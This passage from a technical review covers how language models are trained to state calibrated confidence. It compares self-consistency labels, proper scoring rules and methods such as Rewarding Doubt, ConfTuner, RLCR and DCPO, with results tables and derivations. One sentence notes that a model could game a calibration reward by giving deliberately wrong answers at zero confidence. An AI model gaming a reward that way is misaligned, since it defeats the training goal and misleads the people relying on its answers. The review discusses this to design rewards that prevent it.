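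| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.38 → 0.45 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TriviaQA | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.80 |

On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini began with an accuracy of 0.21 and an ECE of 0.75, which implies an average stated confidence of about 0.96. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.21 would remove nearly all of that error, but the rise in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76 shows that the model also got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On TriviaQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.11 but its AUROC hardly changed, so training mostly lowered its confidence to a more realistic level.

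Comparing the last two columns shows that, in most rows, the confidence a trained model states in one response is nearly as informative as the agreement among ten sampled answers (self-consistency). For GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA, it is slightly more informative. The comparison is rough because self-consistency predicts whether the most frequent answer is right, while the stated confidence refers to the single answer given. It also depends on sampling being informative, and Kapoor and colleagues had found that ten samples did very little to separate right answers from wrong ones in their smaller, older models.

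Accuracy stayed about the same in most rows, as expected when the training text contains the model's own answers. With GSM8K, about three quarters of those answers must have been wrong. The exception is Llama on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy rose from 38 to 45 percent. The most frequent of Llama's ten answers to each question was also right 45 percent of the time on that test, so the model may have learned to give its majority answer directly.

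Steyvers and colleagues also calculated how much a model's stated confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. For GPT-4.1-mini, the reduction rose from zero to 16 percent on GSM8K, from zero to 8 percent on MMLU-Pro, and from 5 to 27 percent on TriviaQA, so most of the uncertainty remained even after training.

### The baseline had no room to reason

GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy of 0.21 on grade-school mathematics is very low for a model released in 2025. The prompt asked for an answer followed by a confidence score, and the output format accepted only an integer as the answer, so the model could not write out its working first. This explains the low accuracy, although Steyvers and colleagues do not describe the condition in those terms.

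The selection of questions lowered accuracy further. The model gave the same answer all ten times on a large share of questions, and the researchers removed many of these to even out the distribution of self-consistency scores. Most of the removed questions were easy. The model's most frequent answer was right for 46 percent of the full GSM8K set but only 23 percent of the test questions.

Both choices make the starting ECE look worse than it would in ordinary use. If the model's average confidence had stayed at 0.96 on the full set, the gap would have been about 0.5. With written reasoning, the gap would probably have been much smaller still, because Nakkiran and colleagues saw near-perfect accuracy in majority answers to such problems, and a confidence of 0.96 is about right at that accuracy. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) advises giving a model enough computation when it answers before trusting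 the confidence it reports.

The fall from 0.75 to 0.04 is so large because the starting point was unusually bad, and a developer whose model reasons before answering shouldn't expect a gain of that size. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the method works, though it was measured with the model's answers restricted in the same way.

The confidence labels depend on how the model answers, because its accuracy does. If a trainer teaches a model to write 0.25 for a problem it has to answer immediately, and users then let it reason first, the model will be badly underconfident. The trainer should sample answers with the same prompt, output format and room for reasoning that the model will have in use, and with a similar mix of easy and hard questions. Training on a harder mix, as in this experiment, would probably leave a model somewhat underconfident on the full set.

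### What the mapping and the noise contribute

Steyvers and colleagues repeated the GPT-4.1-mini experiments without the mapping to observed accuracy, so the model trained on its raw self-consistency. Its ECE ended between 0.23 and 0.40, depending on the dataset and on whether they trained on one dataset or all three. With the mapping, ECE was between 0.04 and 0.08. AUROC was almost the same either way, though on GSM8K it was slightly higher without the mapping (0.79 against 0.76).

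Questions with higher self-consistency generally have higher accuracy, so the mapping changes the scores while mostly preserving their order. Repeated sampling therefore determines discrimination by ranking the questions, while the graded answers determine calibration by setting the confidence level for each score. Ten samples allow only eleven self-consistency scores, so the mapping consists of eleven accuracy rates. A trainer with few reference answers should therefore be able to estimate the mapping on a modest graded set and then label a much larger set of questions by sampling alone, though Steyvers and colleagues did not test this. Some researchers deliberately omit the mapping because they want a model's hedges to match its consistency, whether or not its answers are accurate.

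In a second training task, Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini pairs of questions and trained it to pick the one on which its ten sampled answers agreed more. On GSM8K, the model learned to follow self-consistency more closely without getting better at predicting its own correctness. Its choices matched the self-consistency ranking 61 percent of the time before training and 75 percent after. But in pairs where it answered exactly one question correctly, it picked that question 75 percent of the time before training and 74 percent after. On MMLU-Pro, the match with self-consistency rose from 57 to 72 percent, and the rate of picking the correctly answered question rose from 55 to 64 percent.

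The random noise in the labels led the trained model to use more distinct confidence values, but these were no more accurate. On TriviaQA, the model used 12 distinct values without noise and 81 with it. Lin and colleagues had noticed a similar limit in GPT-3, which seemed to write a given percentage only if that exact number had appeared in its training text. Across the within-domain tests, AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without, and ECE was 0.04 with noise and 0.05 without. In this experiment, the finer distinction between values such as 0.83 and 0.85 came from the noise and did not indicate a more precise estimate.

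The trainer has to estimate all of these targets before training on them, and the model can be no better calibrated than the estimates. *ConfTuner* objects that fine-tuning on such heuristic estimates has limited effectiveness, and it starts from proper scoring rules instead.

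## Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

A trainer can avoid estimating success rates by scoring each stated confidence against the grade of the answer it accompanies. If a model states 70 percent confidence in a wrong answer, the penalty depends only on the stated 0.7 and the grade of 0. One grade is very little evidence of whether 70 percent was a sensible number, but over thousands of answers, a well-chosen penalty is lowest on average when the model states its true chance of being correct.

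The theory is simplest when the answer is fixed and training changes only the confidence. If training can also change the answer, a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, so the reward needs an extra term.

### Proper scores, and why absolute error is not one

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and the outcome that followed. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For a penalty *S*, a stated confidence *c* and an outcome *Y* that equals 1 with probability *p*, a proper rule satisfies

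$$\mathbb{E}[S(p, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}[S(c, Y)] \quad \text{for every } c$$

and a strictly proper rule has equality only at *c* = *p*.

A trainer needs a strictly proper scoring rule. The correctness-only reward is only weakly proper, because it is the same whatever confidence the model states. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives a less trivial example, the zero–one loss, which treats all forecasts on the same side of 0.5 alike. A model trained on it would have no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.99. Rules with a single threshold are still useful, and some rewards for declining to answer average them over many thresholds to get a strictly proper score.

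The Brier penalty is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[(c - Y)^2] = p(1 - c)^2 + (1 - p)c^2 = (c - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The last term does not depend on *c*, and the squared term is zero only when *c* = *p*. If the reward is the negative of the penalty, the expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance.

Take an answer with a 70 percent chance of being correct. The expected Brier penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 at 0.9 and 0.30 at 1.0. Absolute error looks like a harmless substitute, but its expected value is

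$$\mathbb{E}\,|c - Y| = p(1 - c) + (1 - p)c = p + (1 - 2p)c$$

which is a straight line in *c*, so the best confidence is always at one end of the scale. For the same answer it is 0.42 at 0.7 and only 0.30 at 1.0. A model trained on single outcomes with this penalty learns to write 100 percent whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 0 percent otherwise.

The fault is smaller when the target is an average over several attempts. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, point out that Ma and colleagues reward the negative absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed accuracy, which is not a proper score. If the target were simply the share of eight attempts that succeeded, a model with a 95 percent success rate would get all eight right about two thirds of the time, so its best confidence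 would still be 100 percent. But at a success rate of 70 percent, the best confidence would be 75 percent, a much smaller error than single outcomes produce.

The term *p*(1 − *p*) in the Brier formula is the penalty that remains even when the model reports its confidence honestly. A model can reduce it only by distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Models A and B in the worked example were both perfectly calibrated, yet A's average penalty was 0.24 and B's was 0.15. Training on a strictly proper score therefore favours discrimination as well as calibration, to the extent that the model has information to discriminate with.

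Grading errors also distort the confidence that training rewards. If a grader wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct answers, a confidence of 97 percent scores best on average for an answer that is certainly correct.

### Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores

Damani and colleagues list three proper scores for a language model's confidence. Each is written as a reward in the table, so higher is better. The last two rows show how much expected reward the model loses by stating a confidence of 0.5 or 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7.

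| | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if correct | $-(1-c)^2$ | $\ln c$ | $c / \sqrt{c^2 + (1-c)^2}$ |
| Reward if wrong | $-c^2$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | $(1-c) / \sqrt{c^2 + (1-c)^2}$ |
| Range | −1 to 0 | −∞ to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Wrong at 0.9 | −0.81 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| Wrong at 0.99 | −0.98 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| Loss from writing 0.5 at *p* = 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| Loss from writing 0.9 at *p* = 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |

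Scores can be compared only within a column. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) notes that rescaling a proper score gives another proper score that ranks forecasts the same way. A trainer can therefore rescale any of the three to a convenient range.

Raising confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the Brier score by a further 0.17 and the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, by a further 2.30. The last two rows of the table agree with a general result from *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011), which proved that the logarithmic score favours errors towards more uncertainty, the spherical score favours errors towards less, and the Brier score favours neither.

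A confidence closer to 0.5 expresses more uncertainty, but it is not always more cautious. If an answer has a 30 percent chance of being correct, reporting 0.5 raises the expected logarithmic loss by 0.082 compared with reporting 0.3, while reporting 0.1 raises it by 0.154, so the overconfident error is penalized less. The common description of the logarithmic score as especially hard on overconfidence holds for answers that are more likely right than wrong.

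*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a proof that the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred. This property is convenient when the outcomes are all the tokens in a vocabulary, as in pretraining. With only two outcomes, it no longer sets the logarithmic score apart, because the probability of "correct" determines the probability of "wrong". The paper also trains on the other two scores.

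Trainers have to clip the logarithmic score. Without clipping, a model that states 100 percent confidence in a wrong answer would get a reward of minus infinity, and one such case would ruin a training update. Clipping keeps the confidence used in the score between limits such as 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst reward is about −6.9. The score is flat beyond those limits and therefore not strictly proper there, though the affected range is tiny.

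Some trainers add the logarithmic and Brier (quadratic) scores together. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) does so because the logarithmic term strongly corrects confident mistakes, while the bounded Brier term keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) measured the Brier term's contribution in a model that returns probabilities for a set of options without writing text. Removing the term raised ECE only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.104. Most of the test questions came from datasets outside the training mixture.

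### A logarithmic reward for confidence from 0 to 10

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence, using the clipped logarithmic reward. The model first answers a question. Then, with the question and answer as fixed input, it writes an integer from 0 to 10. Dividing that integer by ten gives the confidence. Only the integer's tokens count in the update. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model.

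The researchers clip at 0.001 and rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1, with −3 for a response in the wrong format. Their printed formula takes the logarithm of zero for a wrong answer at full confidence, presumably by mistake, since their text describes clipping at both ends. They do not discuss a side effect of the coarse scale. If the rescaling is linear, writing 10 instead of 9 gains 0.03 when the answer is correct and loses 1.33 when it is wrong, so 10 is the better choice only when the answer has more than a 97.8 percent chance of being marked correct. With a Brier reward, the threshold would be 95 percent. If the grader wrongly rejected 3 percent of correct answers, 9 would therefore be a better choice than 10 for every answer under the researchers' reward.

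The main experiment used Llama 3 8B, trained for two epochs on TriviaQA questions without their supporting documents. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer (F1 score) exceeded 0.5. The table compares the result with the baselines on the same dataset.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated confidence | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.631 |
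| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.307 | 0.638 | 0.627 |
| Five guesses with a probability for each | 0.161 | 0.667 | 0.602 |
| Probability of "True" when judging its own answer | 0.369 | 0.592 | 0.593 |
| Average token probability | 0.316 | 0.780 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among ten reasoning paths | 0.113 | 0.821 | 0.622 |
| PPO-M (adjusted reward model) | 0.326 | 0.527 | 0.575 |
| PPO-C (adjusted reward model) | 0.361 | 0.544 | 0.526 |
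| LACIE (preference training) | 0.120 | 0.720 | not given |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 | 0.593 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 0.631 |

The untrained model mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or above, while the trained model used much more of the scale. The trained model's single score also separated right from wrong answers better than agreement among ten sampled reasoning paths did, and it took a fraction of the computation per question. LACIE's figures come from its own paper, so they are less directly comparable.

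The probe is the most informative baseline because it was also trained on graded answers. Its ECE matches Rewarding Doubt's within the margin of error, but its AUROC is lower. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats supervised training, because the probe was a small network on frozen features, while Rewarding Doubt could change the language model through low-rank adapters. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that adapters help under an ordinary supervised loss. The prompts also differed, so the two methods scored different answers. An adapter trained directly on the logarithmic loss would have been a fairer comparison.

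Results on four other models were less even. AUROC rose from 0.56–0.68 to 0.86–0.91. ECE fell to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe had a lower ECE on all four. A proper score guarantees calibration at the optimum, but the Qwen runs evidently stopped some way short of it. Since those models ranked their answers very well, adjusting their confidence scores after training could probably remove much of the remaining error.

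Accuracy stayed within about 1.6 points of its starting value in every case. The update uses no answer tokens, but it can still change accuracy because the same weights produce both the answers and the confidence.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, and had it state its confidence after each answer. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 and AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.695. Another table in the paper reports an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.727 for what appears to be the same setting, without explaining the difference, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. They separately tested whether the model trained on TriviaQA generalizes to other datasets.

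### A direct loss over the confidence tokens

*ConfTuner* gets a proper score into supervised training without any sampling of confidence values. The model answers a question once, and a grader marks the answer right (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0). At the point where the model would write its confidence, the trainer reads the probabilities of the tokens for 0 to 100 and rescales them to sum to 1. If $q_i$ is the resulting probability of token *i* and *N* is the top of the scale, the loss is

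$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

This "tokenized Brier score" is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write. The average is linear in the probabilities $q_i$, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the best token. The Brier derivation shows that this is the token whose value is closest to the true chance of being correct.

Under the tokenized Brier score, a model trained on right-or-wrong labels therefore doesn't learn to mix "100%" and "0%", whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it does. At a success rate of two thirds, that mixture has an expected score of 0.44, while always writing "67%" gets a better (lower) score of 0.22. A near miss such as "66%" scores almost the same as "67%".

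The researchers trained three open models on HotpotQA, with GPT-4o grading the answers. On new questions from the same dataset, the results were:

| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.29 → 0.29 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.32 → 0.30 |

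Ministral's gain is the most convincing, since its confidence went from nearly useless to informative. Llama's gain came mostly from lowering its confidence to a realistic level. Qwen remained badly overconfident. It was right 29 percent of the time, and if all its calibration error was overconfidence, its stated confidence still averaged about 70 percent. All three models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the versions the researchers retrained with SaySelf and LACIE, but Llama lost three points of accuracy.

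Training used 2,000 questions with one response to each, and took four minutes on four A40 GPUs. SaySelf used 90,000 questions with 100 responses to each.

In ablations on Llama, AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.726 when the model stated its confidence before answering and 0.738 when it answered first. The model had therefore mostly learned to recognise how difficult a question was. A linear classifier on the frozen model's last hidden state, with weights initialised from the model's own output layer, reached an AUROC of 0.736, though its ECE was somewhat higher (0.058 against 0.041). The unmodified model therefore already contained most of the information needed to estimate confidence on the trained task.

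Llama also needed an extra next-token loss. Without it, the model sometimes left out the confidence or repeated text. The tokenized Brier score depends only on the relative probabilities of the confidence tokens, so it doesn't penalize the model for leaving the number out.

The same loss can train one model to judge another's answers. A Llama model trained on GPT-4o's graded responses to HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.11 on GPT-4o's responses, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. But its AUROC was barely higher (0.72 compared with 0.70).

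### When the trainer has to sample

Reinforcement learning and direct losses can lead to the same place, and a short identity shows how. Suppose a model assigns a probability $c_a$ to each of several options, and $y_a$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, samples an option, multiplies its reward by the gradient of the log-probability of that option, and moves the weights accordingly. Let the reward be correctness minus the stated probability, $r_a = y_a - c_a$, treated as a constant when taking the gradient. Antunes and colleagues, who credit the observation to the developer Anthony Maio, write out the expected update:

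$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim c}[r_a \nabla \log c_a] = \sum_a c_a (y_a - c_a) \nabla \log c_a = \sum_a (y_a - c_a) \nabla c_a = -\tfrac{1}{2} \nabla \sum_a (c_a - y_a)^2$$

The middle step uses $c_a \nabla \log c_a = \nabla c_a$. On average, the update moves the model down half the gradient of the Brier score summed over the options. With two options, half that sum equals the single-probability Brier penalty $(c - y)^2$.

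Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.9 and option B 0.1, but A is correct only 70 percent of the time. The expected reward is −0.2 for choosing A and +0.2 for choosing B, so training lowers A's probability. At 0.7 and 0.3, both expected rewards are zero and training stops shifting the probabilities. If the reward depended only on correctness, the expected rewards would be 0.7 and 0.3 whatever the model's probabilities, and training would push A's probability towards 1.

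Sampling is necessary when the trainer can observe only the result of the model's choice. Antunes and colleagues work on routing court documents to the right office, where sending a document to one office reveals only whether that office was correct. If the correct option is known, a direct loss reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. Gan and colleagues tried both on one model and found nearly equal accuracy, 72.0 percent with the direct loss and 71.7 percent with reinforcement learning after 200 steps of supervised training.

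The same reasoning applies to a written confidence, because once a fixed answer has a grade, the trainer can calculate the score of every number the model might write. The *ConfTuner* loss is exactly the expected penalty that reinforcement learning with a Brier reward would estimate by sampling those numbers. *Rewarding Doubt* sampled from only eleven values and needed seven days on one A40 GPU per training run. The two projects used different datasets and amounts of training, so their training times don't fairly compare the two approaches, but the direct loss is the better first choice for a developer who wants only a number after a finished answer.

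A direct loss is impractical when the model reasons in text about its uncertainty before stating a number. Training cannot sum over every possible line of reasoning, so it has to sample some and reward them. The same is true when training is meant to improve both the answer and the confidence.

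## Training answers and confidence together, and what it costs in accuracy

A reward that is meant to improve the answers as well as the confidence has to pay for both. The simplest version takes the usual point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* the stated confidence, it is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Damani and colleagues use the name reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) for training with this reward. If a model states its true chance of being correct, *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so the best response is the answer most likely to be correct, stated with its true probability. Training should lead the model to respond this way, but it can reduce accuracy in practice. The four research groups that have measured this effect report losses from almost nothing to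 more than seven percentage points.

### An RLCR run

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted it to give its reasoning, a final answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1, in that order. For HotpotQA, they used a longer prompt with instructions to list specific doubts and other possible readings of the question, but not to correct the answer. The model received an extra reward, weighted equally with the calibration reward, for including all four parts in the right order.

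For each question, the model wrote 32 responses at a temperature of 0.7. Software graded the answers, and GRPO trained the model on each response's RLCR reward. The researchers made one pass through the data, with no penalty for drifting from the base model. They also left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, expecting this to help on questions where the model was extremely miscalibrated.

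The researchers trained one model on each of two datasets. The first has 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. Two of the paragraphs normally hold the facts needed for the answer. The researchers removed one of these from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the text often shows whether a confident answer is possible. Answers must match the reference exactly. The second dataset has 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics collection. The researchers kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can grade almost perfectly, and dropped those that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved more than 70 percent of the time.

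One example question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but both paragraphs relevant to the answer are missing from the text provided. The RLCR model wrote that he had appeared in French and Italian films and answered "French". It then wrote that the text never gives his nationality, and gave a confidence of 0.4. The model trained only for correctness answered "American". The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching marks both answers wrong.

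### Results on the trained tasks

The table compares RLCR with the correctness-only reward (RLVR) and with several ways of adding confidence estimates to the RLVR model after training. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 new questions, each with both useful paragraphs present. The mathematics figures are averages over new Big-Math problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
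|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| RLVR with a classifier, cross-entropy loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLVR with a classifier, Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
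| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after a supervised warm-up | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower. The 95 percent interval around each accuracy is about three points either way, so we can't tell from this test whether RLCR reduces accuracy slightly or not at all.

The gain in discrimination was smaller. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, against 0.37 for RLVR, but a model that gave 62.1 percent confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence to the right average level. RLCR did better on 500 new questions with paragraphs removed as in training. Its AUROC on these was 0.80, and its Brier score was 0.19, against 0.25 for a constant confidence. RLCR seems to have learned to detect missing evidence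 more reliably than its own mistakes when the evidence was present.

RLCR had a lower average ECE than RLVR on the mathematics datasets, but a higher one on GSM8K (0.12 versus 0.05). The RLVR model answered about 91 percent of the GSM8K problems correctly, so its uniformly high confidence happened to be close to its accuracy. RLCR's advantage came from the harder datasets, where its ECE was 0.12 on MATH-500 and 0.05 on Big-Math, compared with 0.43 and 0.30 for RLVR.

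The HotpotQA result for Qwen2.5-7B was also the best among the three models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.09 from RLVR's 0.38, but its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than using the same confidence for every answer would get. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. RLCR's AUROC was 0.58 with both of these models, and its accuracy was within a point of RLVR's.

### A separate classifier as the alternative

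Each classifier in the table is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that reads the question and the RLVR model's reasoning and answer, then predicts whether the answer is correct. On mathematics, the classifiers matched RLCR's ECE and were much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

RLCR caught up only after a warm-up. Before starting reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 analyze the base model's solutions to 500 problems, without giving confidence numbers, and fine-tuned on the results. Without the warm-up, the model's analyses of mathematics tended to be generic. In one problem about five friends watching films, it failed to subtract some of the films they had watched together and answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis missed the error, discussed the wording of the problem, and gave a confidence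 of 0.6.

On the trained tasks, then, the main argument for RLCR over a classifier is that a developer has to train and run only one large model. For HotpotQA, rescaling the token probabilities may take even less compute. They had the highest AUROC in the table, 0.72, and their ECE was large because they were consistently too high. Rescaling them on a few hundred graded answers would probably remove most of that error, but the comparison includes no rescaled version.

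### What the written analysis adds

RLCR adds a calibration reward and also makes the model write about its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated these two changes on HotpotQA by adding the uncertainty analysis to the RLVR model's prompt and removing it from the RLCR model's.

| Model and prompt | Tokens per response | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
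| RLVR, told to analyse its uncertainty | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| RLCR, told to skip the analysis | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| RLCR | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the RLVR model for an analysis added 132 tokens and barely changed its calibration, whereas the RLCR model stayed fairly well calibrated without one, with an ECE of 0.09. Writing the analysis reduced the RLCR model's ECE to 0.03 but more than doubled the length of its responses. That drop probably overstates the value of the analysis, because the model had always written one in training. A model trained from the start without one might have an ECE below 0.09.

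To test whether the analysis contains information that the solution lacks, the researchers trained some classifiers on RLCR responses with the confidence number deleted and others on RLVR responses, which have no analysis. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers trained with the analysis did better, but at 7 billion the two groups performed about the same. A large enough classifier can apparently get most of the same information from the solution alone.

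They also tried training the confidence in a separate stage. Starting from the finished RLVR model, they applied only the Brier reward, and only to the analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy held at 62.0 percent and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. In this experiment, confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better when it was trained together with the answers than when it was trained afterward.

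### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues argue that the two aims of a combined reward, accuracy and calibration, conflict. They consider all the responses a model might give to one question. Each response has a correctness *R*, which is 1 or 0, and a confidence *φ* between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy *A* is the average of *R* over these responses, and its mean confidence *C* is the average of *φ*. The calibration loss *ℓ*(*C*, *A*) grows as the gap between *C* and *A* widens.

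They make two assumptions: the model is overconfident, so *C* is greater than *A*, and its correct responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. They then compare the direction that raises accuracy with the direction that lowers the calibration loss, and find

$$\langle \nabla A,\; -\nabla \ell \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \varphi) < 0$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product that measures a step by how much it changes the model's distribution of responses. A negative value means a small step in the best direction for one goal sets back the other.

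Suppose half of a model's responses have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 60 percent of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 20 percent of the time. Its mean confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 40 percent. The model can lower its mean confidence by producing more of the less confident responses, but those are wrong more often. Training for accuracy instead pushes it towards the more confident responses.

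This conflict does not contradict the RLCR theorem, which concerns the best possible policy, where the most accurate answers come with calibrated confidence. The conflict is between slopes at the policies training passes through before that, and two objectives can have the same maximum while their slopes disagree elsewhere. In the example, the model could improve calibration without losing accuracy by keeping all its answers and stating lower confidence in them. The conflict also fades as overconfidence falls, because the slope of the calibration loss is zero once *C* equals *A*. The risk is that training might take a poor route or stop before it reaches the best policy.

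Even as a claim about the route, the argument is weaker than it looks. The derivation treats accuracy as fixed inside the calibration loss, although a change in the mix of responses changes accuracy too. If the model in the example produced only its less confident responses, mean confidence would fall to 0.80, but accuracy would fall to 20 percent, and the gap would widen from 0.45 to 0.60. For the squared loss (*C* − *A*)², including the missing term gives

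$$\langle \nabla A,\; -\nabla \ell \rangle = 2(C - A)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, \varphi)\bigr]$$

The variance of *R* is *A*(1 − *A*). The covariance is *A*(1 − *A*) multiplied by the mean confidence of correct responses minus that of wrong responses. This difference cannot exceed 1, so the bracket is never negative, and for an overconfident model the two goals agree.

RLCR's actual reward differs again because it scores each response separately. At a stated confidence *c*, a correct answer earns 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one earns −*c*², a difference of 2*c*. At 95 percent confidence, a correct answer earns 1.9 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under the correctness-only reward, so overconfidence strengthens the incentive to be right. At 5 percent confidence, the difference is only 0.1, about the same as the difference in reward between two wrong answers stated at 5 and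 32 percent. On very hard problems, where an honest confidence is low, small differences in stated confidence can therefore affect the reward as much as finding the right answer. If so, RLCR should lose accuracy mainly on hard problems, and Ma and colleagues' results show that pattern.

### DCPO: one reward for the answer and another for the confidence

Their own method is called decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). The model reasons, answers, and then writes a confidence after a special marker, with no analysis in between. Training uses groups of eight responses and gives each response two rewards. The first is ordinary correctness. The second is

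$$R_c = -\,|\,c - t\,|, \qquad t = \lambda\,\bar{R} + (1 - \lambda)\,R$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's accuracy, *R* is the correctness of the individual answer, and *λ* is normally 0.5. If six of eight responses are correct, the target *t* is 0.875 for each correct response and 0.375 for each wrong one.

GRPO then computes a separate advantage from each reward. The correctness advantage applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence advantage applies only to the confidence tokens. If the model gives a wrong answer with suitably low confidence, training discourages the answer but encourages the low confidence, whereas RLCR combines both rewards into one number for the whole response. Masking the gradient in this way does not fully separate the two goals, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence.

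The second reward uses the absolute error that Tan and colleagues criticised, and the mixed target makes the distortion larger. If a model cannot tell its right attempts from its wrong ones and succeeds 70 percent of the time, it maximises the reward with groups of eight by stating a confidence of about 81 percent. With group accuracy alone as the target, that confidence would be 75 percent. At a success rate of 30 percent, the mixed target gives about 19 percent. Ma and colleagues' calibration theorem assumes a strictly proper score, so it does not cover the reward they used. Squared error with the same target would remove this distortion.

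The mixed target also distorts confidence in the opposite direction. A model that recognises a wrong attempt should give it a confidence near zero, but if six of the eight attempts are correct, the target for a wrong one is still 0.375. The two distortions may partly cancel out, so the evidence for DCPO's calibration has to come from its measured results.

### The AIME24 results and the other benchmarks

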